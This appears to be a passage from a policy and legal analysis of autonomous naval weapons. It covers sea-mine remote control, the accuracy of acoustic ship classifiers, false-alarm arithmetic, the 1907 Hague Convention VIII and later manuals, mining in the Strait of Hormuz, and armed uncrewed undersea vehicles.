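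The US Navy's published mine plan called for remote control in 2000, but a year later the National Research Council found no funding for it. The council considered remote control "critical for dealing with issues of policy and legality". The simplest commands would turn a mine on or off, or sterilise it (make it permanently harmless). More advanced ones would adjust the target signatures as new intelligence came in. The council expected acoustic links to carry these commands, perhaps from a nuclear submarine, and another National Academies volume also mentions electromagnetic links. According to Military Aerospace, the Hammerhead mine has a communications module that can receive updates or report the mine's status, but the module's range is not public.

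A commander's control over an ordinary mine ends at release, but an on/off command restores part of it. The commander can lay the minefield inert during a crisis and arm it only if war starts, which brings the human decision much closer to the attack. The commander can also turn the field off to let a convoy through or after a ceasefire. Signature updates would keep a mine's library current. The Navy never updated CAPTOR's library.

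None of these commands lets anyone see the vessel that the mine is about to attack. They are also one-way, and without a reply, a careful navy would have to treat the field as live until someone checked it.

A cable can restore more control than an acoustic link, but only near a country's own coast. The Civil War operator on shore could look at a ship before firing, and a modern operator with a cable and a radar station overlooking the channel can do much the same.

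### Why most mines had no link

A short order to disarm can travel tens of kilometres by sound, so physics alone does not explain why most mines lacked remote commands. The order must also be sent from within range, which a shore station can do in home waters but which requires a ship, a submarine or a relay laid nearby when the mines are off an enemy port. This fits the council's 2000 survey, which describes controlled mines as mainly defensive weapons for closing straits and other confined waters.

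For the United States, the best-documented reasons are a lack of money and low priority. The Navy funded about 240 person-years of mine development in 1987 and 36 in 2000, and planned to fund none in 2002. The council reported that officers found mining unexciting because results came slowly. Officers also measured success by ships sunk, so a minefield that stopped traffic without sinking anything could look like a failure. Aircraft, many of them from the Air Force, delivered most mines, and no strong sponsor within the Navy argued for better mines.

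An opponent who could forge the arming command might also use the mines against the navy that laid them. UNIDIR mentions the risk of enemy takeover as a general reason to avoid communicating under water, but does not name a mine that was built without remote control because of it. Secrecy and fear of enemy use are plausible motives, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence about budgets.

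### Whether the missing link made mines autonomous

Armies and navies chose autonomous mines even where a communication link was available, so the lack of one cannot be the main reason that mines attack on their own. Armies could control land mines by wire or, later, by radio, and some did, but they still laid millions that exploded under whoever stepped on them. The Confederates had a working electrical link and still used contact mines.

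Mines are autonomous mainly because they are useful when nobody has to be there. The council lists among their advantages that they stay in place day and night, free ships for other work and keep crews out of danger. Requiring an operator to approve each attack would remove much of that benefit, even with a perfect communication link. Mines that do have links are still largely autonomous. The Seppia, for example, accepts remote control, but its own sensors select the target.

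The limits of underwater communication had more effect on what happened after a mine was laid. A CAPTOR in the middle of the ocean was too far from shore for a practical cable, and ordinary radio could not reach it. The Navy had designed it for allied and international waters, where a live mine left over after a war would endanger friendly and neutral submarines. A cheap, reliable link could have let someone turn the mine off, though it would not have put a person in charge of each attack. The mine had no such link partly because of physics and partly, on the American evidence, because of years of neglect.

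### Recognising ships by sound

A mine that classifies vessels by sound needs software that can tell them apart. Navies keep their results secret, but civilian researchers publish theirs. These researchers train neural networks on hydrophone recordings, which they label using the radio signals that ships broadcast to identify themselves.

Some published systems classify ships by sound with nearly perfect accuracy. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted a network built for human speech to sort ships recorded in Canada's Strait of Georgia into four types, with 99.3% accuracy. In *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks*, Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik (2025) reached 96.6% on other recordings from the same strait.

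These tests are much easier than what a mine has to do. Researchers commonly cut a long recording into clips of a few seconds, then use some clips for training and others for testing. A test clip may therefore have been recorded seconds after a training clip of the same ship. The network can score well by recognizing that particular ship, without learning what tankers or tugs have in common.

*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by keeping every ship in the test out of the training data. One network's accuracy fell from 89% to 42% on recordings from the collection that Elsborg and colleagues used, and from 71% to 59% on the Canadian collection that Huang and colleagues used. Hashemi and colleagues then built a larger collection from the same strait, with recordings of 4,218 vessels. Their best network was 66.5% accurate at distinguishing four ship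 types and an empty sea, where guessing would give 20%.

More data improved the results slowly. Doubling the number of different ships added about 2.5 percentage points, and doubling the hours of recording added about one. If the trend for ships continued, reaching 95% would take about eleven more doublings, or recordings of more than six million ships, far more than the world's merchant fleet. Collecting more of the same recordings will therefore not be enough, though better networks may well improve faster than this trend.

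*ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reported a similar result using 4,521 hours of recordings. Its best network correctly identified which of four types a ship belonged to in 69.4% of recordings of unfamiliar ships. Extra training recordings from the hydrophones used in the test seemed to help slightly more than recordings from elsewhere, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

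Unfamiliar waters can make the task harder again. Huang and colleagues trained networks on the Canadian ships and tested them on 30 recordings of passenger ships off Spain. Older types of network were right 53% to 70% of the time. The speech network correctly classified 80% of five-second clips and 29 of the 30 whole recordings (97%). This is the most encouraging result for a mine that has to work far from where its signatures were recorded. But every ship in the test was a passenger ship, so a network that always answered "passenger ship" would have scored 100%. The test did not measure false alarms, which are the errors that matter most for a neutral vessel.

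Even detecting that a ship is nearby can be hard at a new site. *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan, 2026) describes ship-detection software built using about 908,000 recordings from eastern Canadian waters. Its score is how often it would rank a recording with a ship above one without, so 50% is chance. It scored 66% when recordings from the same stations appeared in training and 61% at new stations. The software used only five simple measurements of each recording, and many of the ships, which were up to 50 km away, were probably inaudible. A good military sonar should do much better, but it would probably also do somewhat worse at a new site than at a familiar one.

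Recognising an individual ship is harder than recognising its type. Cao and colleagues' network picked the right ship from 50 known ones 53% of the time. Tyagi (2026), in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, used a stricter test, in which software had to match recordings of 40 ships from separate passages. It ranked the right ship first 25% of the time. An automated version of the traditional method, which compares the steady tones of a ship's machinery, scored 26%, and combining the two gave 35%. Further training on recordings from a second set of hydrophones improved results for the ships in those recordings but not for others. Tyagi concluded that the method could give a human analyst a shortlist but could not identify a ship by itself, which a mine would have to do.

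New ships also keep arriving after training ends. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) split the Canadian recordings by date, training a network on the earlier ones and testing it on the later ones. Almost 60% of the later samples came from ships that were absent from the earlier ones. A mine with a fixed library has the same problem for as long as it stays in the water.

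These studies do not directly measure how well CAPTOR or Hammerhead works. Their labels come from ships' radio broadcasts, which submerged submarines do not make, and Cao and colleagues' recordings contain less than 11 hours of military vessels of any kind. Navies have private recordings of submarines. A mine's task is also easier than sorting merchant ships into four types, because the mine mainly has to separate submarines from everything else and can use active sonar. But modern submarines are much quieter than tugs, and their crews try to avoid being recognised.

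### How many attacks would be on the wrong vessel

Suppose 500 other vessels pass a mine for every enemy submarine. Suppose also that the mine's software recognises 95% of enemy submarines and mistakes 1% of the other vessels for enemy submarines. Both assumed percentages are generous compared with the results of the civilian tests.

For each enemy submarine that passes, the mine would make an average of 0.95 correct attacks and 5 mistaken ones, so 84% of its attacks would be on the wrong vessel. The software would still classify 99% of passing vessels correctly, but enemy submarines are so rare that a small error rate among the other vessels produces most of the attacks.

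The general formula is

share of attacks on the wrong vessel = Nf / (Nf + d)

where N is the number of other vessels per enemy submarine, f is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. (It treats the mine as reloadable for simplicity. A real CAPTOR had one torpedo, so its first mistake would also use up the mine.) Improving detection from 95% to 100% would barely help, because 83% of attacks would still be mistakes. To bring that share down to 10%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 4,700.

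Changing the site can do more than improving the software:

| Situation | Other vessels per enemy submarine | Mistaken attacks per enemy submarine | Share of attacks on the wrong vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy strait | 5,000 | 50 | 98% |
| Original example | 500 | 5 | 84% |
| Quieter route | 50 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Remote water | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Original example, with a depth check | 500 | 0.05 | 5% |
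| The same, but two of the 500 are neutral submarines | 500 | 1.05 | 52% |

Ship traffic varies widely from place to place. At the quietest of Spadon and colleagues' sites, 0.5% of recordings had an identified ship within 50 km, and at the busiest 99.8% did. A navy needs to lay its mines where enemy submarines are likely to pass, so it can't simply choose the quietest water. The narrow passages that force submarines together also concentrate merchant ships.

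The fifth row adds a check like the one in CAPTOR's patent and assumes that it rejects 99% of the surface ships the sound classifier wrongly accepted. With this check, a busy route looks as safe as remote water. The check works better in the deep ocean, where a submarine can be hundreds of metres below any ship's keel, than in a shallow strait, where the two may be close together. Depth makes less difference to the sonar itself. In *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025), a detection model scored about 97% in water 1,000 and 2,000 m deep and 96% in water 100 m deep, on a measure where 50% is chance.

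A depth check cannot protect submarines that are not the enemy's. The last row assumes that two of the 500 vessels are neutral submarines and that the software mistakes half of such submarines for enemy ones, because two submarines sound more alike than a submarine and a tanker do. More than half of the attacks would then be on the wrong vessel, and nearly all the vessels wrongly attacked would be neutral submarines. A navy can route its own submarines around the minefield, but it can protect neutral ones only by warning their governments, and the warning would also reveal the mines' location to the enemy.

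The table also applies only while the war continues. After a ceasefire there are no enemy submarines to attack, so every attack is a mistake, no matter how accurate the software is.

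## The law of sea mines and how far it is obeyed

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid large numbers of contact mines off Manchuria and Korea. Many broke loose and drifted into the path of coastal shipping, and boats were still hitting them after the war ended. China had stayed neutral, but mines killed 500 to 600 of its civilians, according to its delegate at a 1907 conference at The Hague.

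*The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) traces Hague Convention VIII, adopted in October 1907, to the unrestricted mining of the Russo-Japanese War. The convention is still the only treaty specifically about sea mines. Its preamble says that the delegates could not yet forbid automatic contact mines, so they set out to restrict them. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, emerging naval powers wanted to keep mines for blockades and for hampering pursuers, and the treaty was a compromise.

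### What the treaty requires

In the US State Department's English text, Article 1 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. All three rules depend on a mechanism inside the weapon, since nobody in 1907 could send an order to a drifting mine.

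A country at war that uses anchored mines must take "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If it stops watching them, it must tell shipowners and other governments where the danger zones are as soon as military needs permit. A neutral country that mines its own coast must give this warning in advance.

When the war ends, each side removes the mines it laid. If some of them are off the enemy's coast, it tells the enemy where they are, and the enemy clears its own waters.

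The treaty therefore calls for a fail-safe, a time limit, a public warning and a clean-up, none of which requires communication with the mine. It does not require mines to distinguish between ships, which no contact mine could do.

### When the hour begins

The one-hour limit for unanchored mines runs from the moment the person who laid them loses control of them. The original French wording is "aura perdu le contrôle" ("will have lost control"), which appears beside the English in the official American print of the *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907). Some accounts instead count the hour from the moment of laying. Nasu and Letts leave out the hour and write that unanchored mines must become harmless as soon as control over them is lost.

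The difference hardly matters for a mine that a fleeing crew drops behind its ship, because the crew loses control of it almost at once. But if a crew kept a mine on a line beside its boat, it could tend the mine for a week, and the hour would start only when the line broke or the boat left. In this one case, the 1907 delegates made the loss of human control start a weapon's countdown to becoming harmless.

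The treaty is similarly unclear about torpedoes, because it does not specify when a torpedo that can turn back has missed. A torpedo that runs straight has missed once it passes its target, but the German T5 could circle back and hit on its third pass. Practice does little to settle the question, since the Lieber Institute counted only three submarine attacks on warships between the end of the Second World War and early 2025.

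### Loopholes

Article 2 forbids mining an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a commander who also hopes to sink a warship complies with it. Article 3 lets the navy that laid the mines decide when to issue the warning, and that navy can always find a military reason to wait. The article also does not specify the "limited time" after which anchored mines should become harmless. The French text is even weaker on this point, since it requires this only "dans la mesure du possible", or as far as possible.

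Article 6 set no deadline for countries whose mines lacked the required safety devices. They promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The treaty's wording also covers only automatic contact mines, not influence mines.

Article 7, the general participation clause, weakened the treaty most. Under it, the treaty applies only between countries that have joined it, and only if every country fighting in the war has joined. If ten members are at war and one non-member enters the war on either side, the rules stop applying even among the ten members.

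Russia, whose war with Japan had led to the treaty, never joined. China did not accede until May 1917, according to the Dutch government's record of the parties, Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, counts 38 signatures and 28 ratifications. Spain and Portugal are not parties either. As a result, Haines (2014) found in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907.

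The delegates had expected to improve on the 1907 treaty. It entered into force on 26 January 1910 for an initial seven years, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Its members promised to reopen the question of contact mines six months before that period ended, which would have been July 1916. By then Britain, France and Germany were at war, and no later conference has replaced the treaty.

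### Corfu Channel and Nicaragua

A rule can also bind states through custom, meaning general practice that they accept as law. Two judgments of the International Court of Justice brought the duty to warn closer to being customary law.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships, whoever had laid it. Albania had not joined Hague VIII, which applies in wartime, and the two countries were at peace, so the Court based the duty to warn on "certain general and well-recognized principles", including elementary considerations of humanity.

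The Court ruled against Britain on a different point, holding that the Royal Navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel without Albania's consent three weeks after the explosions. A country whose ships have just hit mines does not automatically gain the right to clear them from another country's waters.

The second case arose from mines that the United States laid at Nicaraguan ports in 1984 without announcing them. As Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* recounts, the Court found in 1986 that this failure to give warning broke customary law. The duty to warn therefore no longer binds only the states that have joined the treaty.

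Lawyers still disagree about the treaty's other rules. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues*, written during the 2026 war with Iran, treats them as custom that binds every state. Plotnikov is more doubtful, because Article 7 restricts the treaty to its members and the Court has never declared the whole of it customary. He concludes that the treaty reflects older principles, such as distinguishing military from civilian targets and taking precautions, and that those principles bind everyone. (His abstract goes further and calls it highly likely that the treaty itself has become custom.)

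The disagreement affects the details more than the general aims. A duty to take precautions plainly rules out scattering live mines in a shipping lane. But it does not specify one hour, so on Plotnikov's argument it is harder to hold a non-member such as Russia to that limit.

### The San Remo and Newport manuals

In 1994 a group of lawyers and naval officers completed the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*. The manual is not a treaty, but many armed forces draw on it. It keeps most of the 1907 rules on mines and extends them to every kind of mine.

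| Subject | Hague VIII | San Remo Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mines covered | Automatic contact mines | All mines |
| Drifting mines | Harmless within an hour of losing control | The same, and directed against a military objective |
| Anchored mines | Harmless on breaking loose | Harmless on breaking loose or if control is "otherwise lost" |
| Torpedoes | Harmless after missing | Harmless at the end of their run |
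| Warning | Once the mines are unwatched, as soon as military needs permit | On laying armed mines or arming laid ones, unless they can detonate only against military objectives |
| Records | No separate rule | Record where the mines are |
| Neutral ships | "Every possible precaution" | Safe alternative routes |
| After the war | Each side removes its own mines | The same, plus efforts to agree on joint clearance |

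The torpedo rule is clearer in this version, because a homing torpedo's run ends when its fuel or battery runs out, however many times it has circled. An encapsulated mine such as CAPTOR has to meet two of the rules. Its capsule must become harmless if the mooring breaks, and its torpedo must become harmless at the end of its run.

The phrase about control being "otherwise lost" is harder to interpret. If control required a communication link, a minelayer's crew would lose it when they sailed away, and every ordinary moored mine would have to become harmless at once. Navies that accept the manual's rules still lay such mines, so they must take control to mean something weaker, perhaps that the mine stays where the crew put it and works as they set it. People who insist on meaningful human control over each attack are asking for much more.

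The manual also provides that a navy that lays its mines switched off need not give notice until it arms them. This rule suits mines that can be commanded remotely.

*The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* is the more recent restatement, and its second edition came out in 2025. *David Letts on the “Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare”* (2025) finds no major change of doctrine between the two editions. According to Plotnikov, the manual distinguishes contact mines from influence mines but does not settle whether the 1907 rules cover both. The military manuals of Britain, New Zealand and Norway apply the rules to both, while France's is ambiguous. Plotnikov found no country that claims influence mines are exempt.

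Just Security's experts, citing both manuals and the US Navy's handbook, describe a duty to warn as soon as military conditions allow, which restores the leeway given in 1907. They add that a navy may not mine areas so large that it closes them to all traffic, or use mines to block neutral ships from an international strait.

### Mines that need no warning

The San Remo Manual's exception for selective mines makes sense because warnings exist to protect ships that are not lawful targets. If a mine cannot hurt those ships, announcing it helps only the enemy, whose submarines will avoid it.

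However, the mine must be one that "can only" detonate against military objectives, which leaves no room for an error rate. Even a looser reading that allowed just under a 1% chance of any mistaken attack would be demanding. If 10,000 merchant ships passed the mine while it was live, it could misjudge no more than about one ship in a million. The sound classifier and depth check in the earlier example together let through one surface ship in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 63%.

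Some distinctions the law requires depend on things a mine cannot sense. A hospital ship may have the same engines as a troop carrier. The manual also protects a vessel that has surrendered, although it would sound the same as before. A merchant ship can become a lawful target by carrying troops or sailing in an enemy convoy, without any change to its hull or propeller.

A mine like CAPTOR comes closest to qualifying for the exception, because its depth check protects merchant ships. But the check does not protect neutral submarines, and a navy that relied on the exception would not warn their governments.

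No outsider can check such a claim in advance either. The navy that lays the mines decides whether they are selective enough, and it keeps their signatures and test results secret. A government more confident in its mines' sensors would give less public warning, and the first evidence that it was wrong might be a sunken ship. The exception also has a weak legal basis, since it appears in neither the 1907 treaty nor the summary of current rules by Just Security's experts.

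### Why the landmine treaties do not help

States have regulated mines on land far more strictly than mines at sea. A 1980 protocol to the UN weapons convention, under which diplomats are now discussing autonomous weapons, restricts how armies use mines. Its first article excludes anti-ship mines at sea and in inland waterways. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines does not cover anti-ship mines either, because it applies only to mines that a person sets off. Sweden proposed a further protocol on naval mines but found little support.

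The rules for land mines include precise time limits. Under a 1996 revision of the protocol, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Governments have never agreed on a number of days or a failure rate for anchored sea mines.

### The world wars

Britain and Germany had both ratified Hague VIII, but it did not bind them in the First World War. Its general participation clause required every belligerent to be a party, and Russia, which was not, was fighting from the first week. A German ship laid mines off the Suffolk coast on 5 August 1914, and a British cruiser struck one and sank the next morning. In November Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, blaming German mining, and told neutral ships to follow set routes. The declaration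 was a public warning, but the area was so large that many neutral ships could not avoid it.

In the Second World War, Germany laid magnetic mines off British ports without announcing where. These were influence mines, which the treaty's wording would not have covered even if the treaty had been in force. Operation Starvation, the American mining campaign against Japan in 1945, was mainly meant to stop merchant traffic. But the mines also threatened warships, so commerce was arguably not their "sole object".

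Governments took the duty to clear mines more seriously. After 1945 the Allies divided European waters into zones and assigned countries to sweep them. This was strongly in their own interest, since every trading nation wanted its ports and fishing grounds back. But clearance was never complete, and navies still find mines from both world wars in the North Sea and the Baltic.

### Haiphong, 1972

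The American mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, followed the rules much more closely. It began on 9 May 1972, when naval aircraft dropped 36 mines in the approaches, though War on the Rocks dates it to July. President Nixon announced the operation on television as it happened. The mines were set to stay inert for three days so that foreign ships could leave, and some did. American aircraft laid more than 11,000 further mines over the following months, mostly bombs converted to react to passing vessels.

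The crews also set the mines to become harmless after a fixed time. The peace agreement of January 1973 required the United States to remove or deactivate them, and its navy swept the waters from February to July in Operation End Sweep. War on the Rocks reports that most had already become safe by then. Only one mine exploded during the sweeping.

No one could communicate with these mines once they were laid. Their designers and the people who planned the operation controlled them by choosing where to lay them, setting an arming delay and a time limit, and announcing them publicly, and the mines could be made safe on schedule. But the United States gave up little by announcing them, because it wanted merchant ships to stay away from Haiphong and a warning achieved that without sinking any. A navy hunting submarines has an incentive to keep its mines secret.

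The United States also used clearance as a bargaining tool. In April 1973 it suspended the sweep for about two months to put pressure on North Vietnam, which it accused of breaking the peace agreement.

Compliance since then is harder to judge. Russia and Ukraine have both allegedly used mines in the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and some anchored mines have broken loose and drifted. Ukraine says Russia captured some of its mines in Crimea in 2014, so even a recovered mine may not show who laid it. Plotnikov, a Ukrainian lawyer, finds strong grounds to believe that Ukraine has complied with the 1907 rules, but both governments keep most of the relevant facts secret.

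### What Iran laid in the Strait of Hormuz

The most important recent test of the law has been the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman.

Iran had a stock of 2,000 to 6,000 mines. *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (Sutton, 2026) describes the main types. The Maham-1 is a moored contact mine of the kind the 1907 delegates knew. The Maham-3 is also moored but reacts to sound, and the Maham-2 lies on the bottom and reacts to sound or magnetism. Iran's influence mines can have an arming delay of several days and a ship counter.

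Sutton's guide shows which mines Iran owned, but that is not evidence of which it laid. The best available figure comes from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, which said in June that about 80 mines were in key shipping lanes. The figure appears in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. By early September, the only confirmed sighting the article cited was by a Pakistani survey ship in May, and maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes. Analysts saw no clear support in satellite images for some of Iran's claims.

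### Whether Iran recorded or announced the mines

American and Iranian officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the mines' positions are known. In April, US officials said that crews in small boats had laid the mines in the dark without mapping them, and that some had drifted. In late August, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that only Iran knew where they were.

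Each government has a reason to give its version, since the claim that Iran was careless helps the American case, while secret charts would give Iran something to bargain with. Either version would cause Iran legal problems. If Iran kept no records, it broke the duty to record where it laid its mines and cannot reliably remove them. If it has charts, it has withheld information that would protect neutral ships.

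Iran did give some warning. Its Revolutionary Guards said that ships could collide with mines, and later published charts of corridors through Iranian waters. *Mined and Blockaded* argues that this was not proper notice, since ships needed Iran's permission to use the corridors and Iran planned to charge $2 million per vessel. That seems right, because Iran's warnings gave captains a reason to seek its permission, while the 1907 rules require warnings so that captains know where the danger is and can avoid it.

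The article's argument that Iran broke the rules is weaker on drifting mines than on warning and records. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and an unanchored one within an hour after the crew loses control of it. The American account does not establish which kind drifted, or whether any were still live.

Gharibabadi had earlier argued that "wartime conditions cannot be governed by peacetime rules", according to Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026). Chatham House accepts that Iran may attack American and Israeli warships while the conflict lasts. But Gharibabadi's argument does not excuse the mining, because the law on mines was written for war. Just Security's experts say mining is unlawful if it effectively denies neutral merchant ships passage through the strait. Iran has also said it placed mines in Omani waters. If Oman is neutral,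 which is disputed, the rules forbid mining there altogether.

### How long clearance took

American forces began clearing mines in April. Uncrewed boats and submersibles searched the seabed with sonar, and divers attached explosive charges to suspected mines, mostly at night. On 28 August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, announced that they had cleared the transit routes. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) reports that the work took four and a half months.

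Cooper gave no count of mines and claimed success only for the two main routes. President Trump made the larger claim that all the mines were gone from the strait's international waters. On the day of Cooper's announcement, the British office that advises merchant ships in the region still marked a mined area on its charts.

The two governments also argued about who should clear the mines. In June Iran rejected a French offer to help and said that under its memorandum with the United States it alone could clear the strait, according to *Only Iran can demine Hormuz Strait under MoU with US* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The 1907 treaty does give each country a duty to clear its own mines, but that duty applies after the war. The San Remo Manual encourages joint operations, and *Evolving Legalities of Post-Conflict Mine Clearance*, from the National Maritime Foundation, an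 Indian research institute, finds that clearance is gradually becoming a shared task. Fighting resumed in July, Just Security reports, so the question soon had less practical importance.

### Mines that may not exist

Two days after Cooper's announcement, American forces struck launchers on Larak Island that they said were about to fire rockets carrying mines into the strait. *US cleared Hormuz mines* (Stephen N R, 2026) explains that mines delivered this way could close a lane again soon after it is cleared. On 31 August Iran claimed that a supertanker had hit two mines. Three days later it said it had laid more on routes to the south, according to Anadolu's *Iran claims new naval mines laid in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Central Command called the reports of tankers hitting mines disinformation.

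The claims continued into the autumn. At the end of October, Iran's military said a tanker east of the strait had caught fire after striking a mine, and Iran declared the strait closed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Declares Strait Of Hormuz Closed As Army Reports Tanker Fire* (2026). *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reports that by 21 November the Revolutionary Guards were announcing such strikes daily and that naval experts doubted the claims.

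Iran may have gained more by exaggerating its minefields than by hiding them, which was what the 1907 delegates worried navies would do. War-risk insurance for a typical supertanker rose to as much as $10 million, about ten times the pre-war price, although no mine strike had been confirmed by early September. Hague VIII requires a country to announce real danger zones but does not prohibit announcing false ones. A shipowner who hears that a lane is mined has to take the claim seriously until someone searches the seabed, and Iran can repeat the claim the next day. Iran has since told ships to coordinate their passage with its forces to avoid mines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran warns vessels to coordinate passage in Hormuz to avoid mines*.

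## Armed uncrewed undersea vehicles

A mine has to wait for a ship to come to it, but an uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) can carry mines or torpedoes to wherever a navy wants them. "Extra-large" UUVs are the size of a small submarine. The US Navy published a master plan for UUVs in 2000, and its 2004 update listed strikes among nine possible missions. In January 2026, Furgolle found that navies still used UUVs mainly for surveillance and for dealing with mines. One reason is that a UUV has to operate without help at sea for days or weeks before it can attack anything.

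### Weeks at sea without instructions

Satellite positioning relies on radio, so a submerged vehicle has to calculate its position from its own movements. Inertial sensors measure every turn and change of speed, and a Doppler sonar measures speed over the seabed from the pitch of the echoes. Small errors add up over a long voyage. A vehicle travelling at 5 knots for ten days covers 1,200 nautical miles, and a constant heading error of a tenth of a degree puts it 2 miles off course.

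The vehicle can correct its position estimate by comparing the seabed with a stored map or, where acoustic beacons have been laid, by timing their signals. Timing requires an accurate clock, because one that drifts by one part in a million is off by 86 milliseconds after a day, long enough for sound to travel 130 m. Britain's Excalibur has carried an optical atomic clock at sea, according to the UK Government. The simplest correction is to surface for a satellite fix.

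Furgolle names communications and endurance as the areas that limit today's vehicles most. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises with the cube of its speed, while its electronics draw much the same power at any speed. A battery holding energy E therefore gives a range of

range = Ev / (h + kv³)

where v is the speed, h is the power the electronics draw and k depends on the hull and propeller. Range is greatest at the speed where the propeller draws half as much power as the electronics.

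Suppose a vehicle's battery holds 400 kilowatt-hours, its electronics draw 2 kW and its propeller draws 1 kW at 4 knots. The vehicle can run for 133 hours and cover 533 nautical miles. At 8 knots the propeller draws 8 kW, and the vehicle can run for only 40 hours and cover 320 nautical miles. A better sonar and a computer to interpret its data might draw another 2 kW, which would also cut the range at 4 knots to 320 nautical miles. A vehicle that identifies its targets more carefully may therefore have to operate closer to its launch point.

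Collisions are easiest to avoid in deep water. Hardly any merchant ship reaches more than 25 m below the surface, so a vehicle at 50 m can pass underneath, though it still has to avoid wrecks, submarines and fishing nets. Indonesian fishermen netted what was probably a Chinese military underwater glider in 2021. The risk is greatest when the vehicle surfaces, and other ships can do little to avoid a collision because they can hardly see a vehicle lying low in the water. France requires civilian maritime drones to carry markings and pass safety inspections. Furgolle expects the French Navy to adopt similar rules, but thinks less scrupulous states may not.

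A submarine's crew can try to repair a fault, but an uncrewed vehicle's software has to detect it and carry out a response that engineers wrote beforehand, such as returning home, surfacing or sinking. All of these responses are problematic for an armed vehicle. If it surfaces, an enemy may capture it and its torpedoes, and if it sinks, it leaves live weapons on the seabed. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone close to the drone's own ship and returned it a few days later. Furgolle expects navies to fit devices for recovery or self-destruction, at extra cost.

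The software also has to control when the vehicle surfaces. At the surface, the vehicle can get a position fix, a satellite link and, if it has a diesel generator, air to run it. But radar and passing aircraft can find it there. A fixed timetable is easy to program, but an enemy frigate may be overhead at the scheduled time. Software that can postpone surfacing has to balance that danger against the risk of running down the battery or missing an order.

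None of these tasks involves selecting a target, so a vehicle could do all of them perfectly without being able to tell a warship from a civilian ship.

Civilian vehicles have demonstrated longer voyages than military ones. In 2009 a glider from Rutgers University crossed the Atlantic in 221 days, moving by small changes in its buoyancy, which take very little power. It surfaced regularly to report its position and receive instructions, so it was never out of contact for long. Larger vehicles have much shorter records under water. Anduril, the American company behind Australia's Ghost Shark, has reported a 100-hour submerged voyage by its Dive-XL. Janes credits the smaller Dive-LD with missions of up to ten days, but this is a stated capability that may not have been demonstrated at sea.

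There is much less evidence on target selection. According to Furgolle, onboard processors can already classify and locate an object by sonar and report it in a short text message, but the vehicles' behaviour is still largely pre-programmed. He thought fully autonomous military missions were a long way off. Software is improving quickly, so his judgement may become outdated sooner for classification than for batteries or underwater links. No public trial seems to have shown an armed vehicle spending weeks at sea and then finding, identifying and attacking a ship on its own.

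### The leading programmes

Boeing's Orca, built for the US Navy, is the largest of the Western vehicles. It is about 26 m long with its payload module, and Boeing gives its range as up to 6,500 nautical miles, a distance that would take three months at 3 knots. It can stay submerged for only a few days at a time, because a diesel generator then has to recharge its batteries. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office found the programme at least three years late and 64% over its original cost estimate. Boeing delivered a test vehicle in December 2023.

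The Navy is developing two weapon payloads for Orca. Quwa's *The US Navy Is Building a Seabed Torpedo Launcher Sized for Orca* describes Hunter as a payload for laying mines and Liberator as a torpedo launcher that Orca would leave on the seabed. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Pairs Heavyweight Torpedo with USV in a New Program Effort* says Hunter might also carry Mk 48 torpedoes, but calls this unclear.

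Australia has gone further towards buying a fleet. In September 2025 it signed a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract for Ghost Sharks, and the Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) lists strike among their roles. Shephard's *Anduril Australia wins A$1.7 billion Ghost Shark XL-AUV contract* reports that the government has not disclosed how many it is buying and that entry into service was planned for January 2026. Breaking Defense's *First Ghost Shark extra large AUV delivered to Australian navy* (2025) reports that the navy received its first one in late 2025.

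Furgolle gives the Ghost Shark's weight as 3 tons, which is hard to believe for a vehicle that Janes compares to a school bus. Its weapons are also uncertain. Seapower (2025) reports that the Dive-XL, the commercial vehicle the Ghost Shark is based on, can carry dozens of Anduril's small Copperhead torpedoes, but that figure comes from the manufacturer and doesn't establish what Australia will load.

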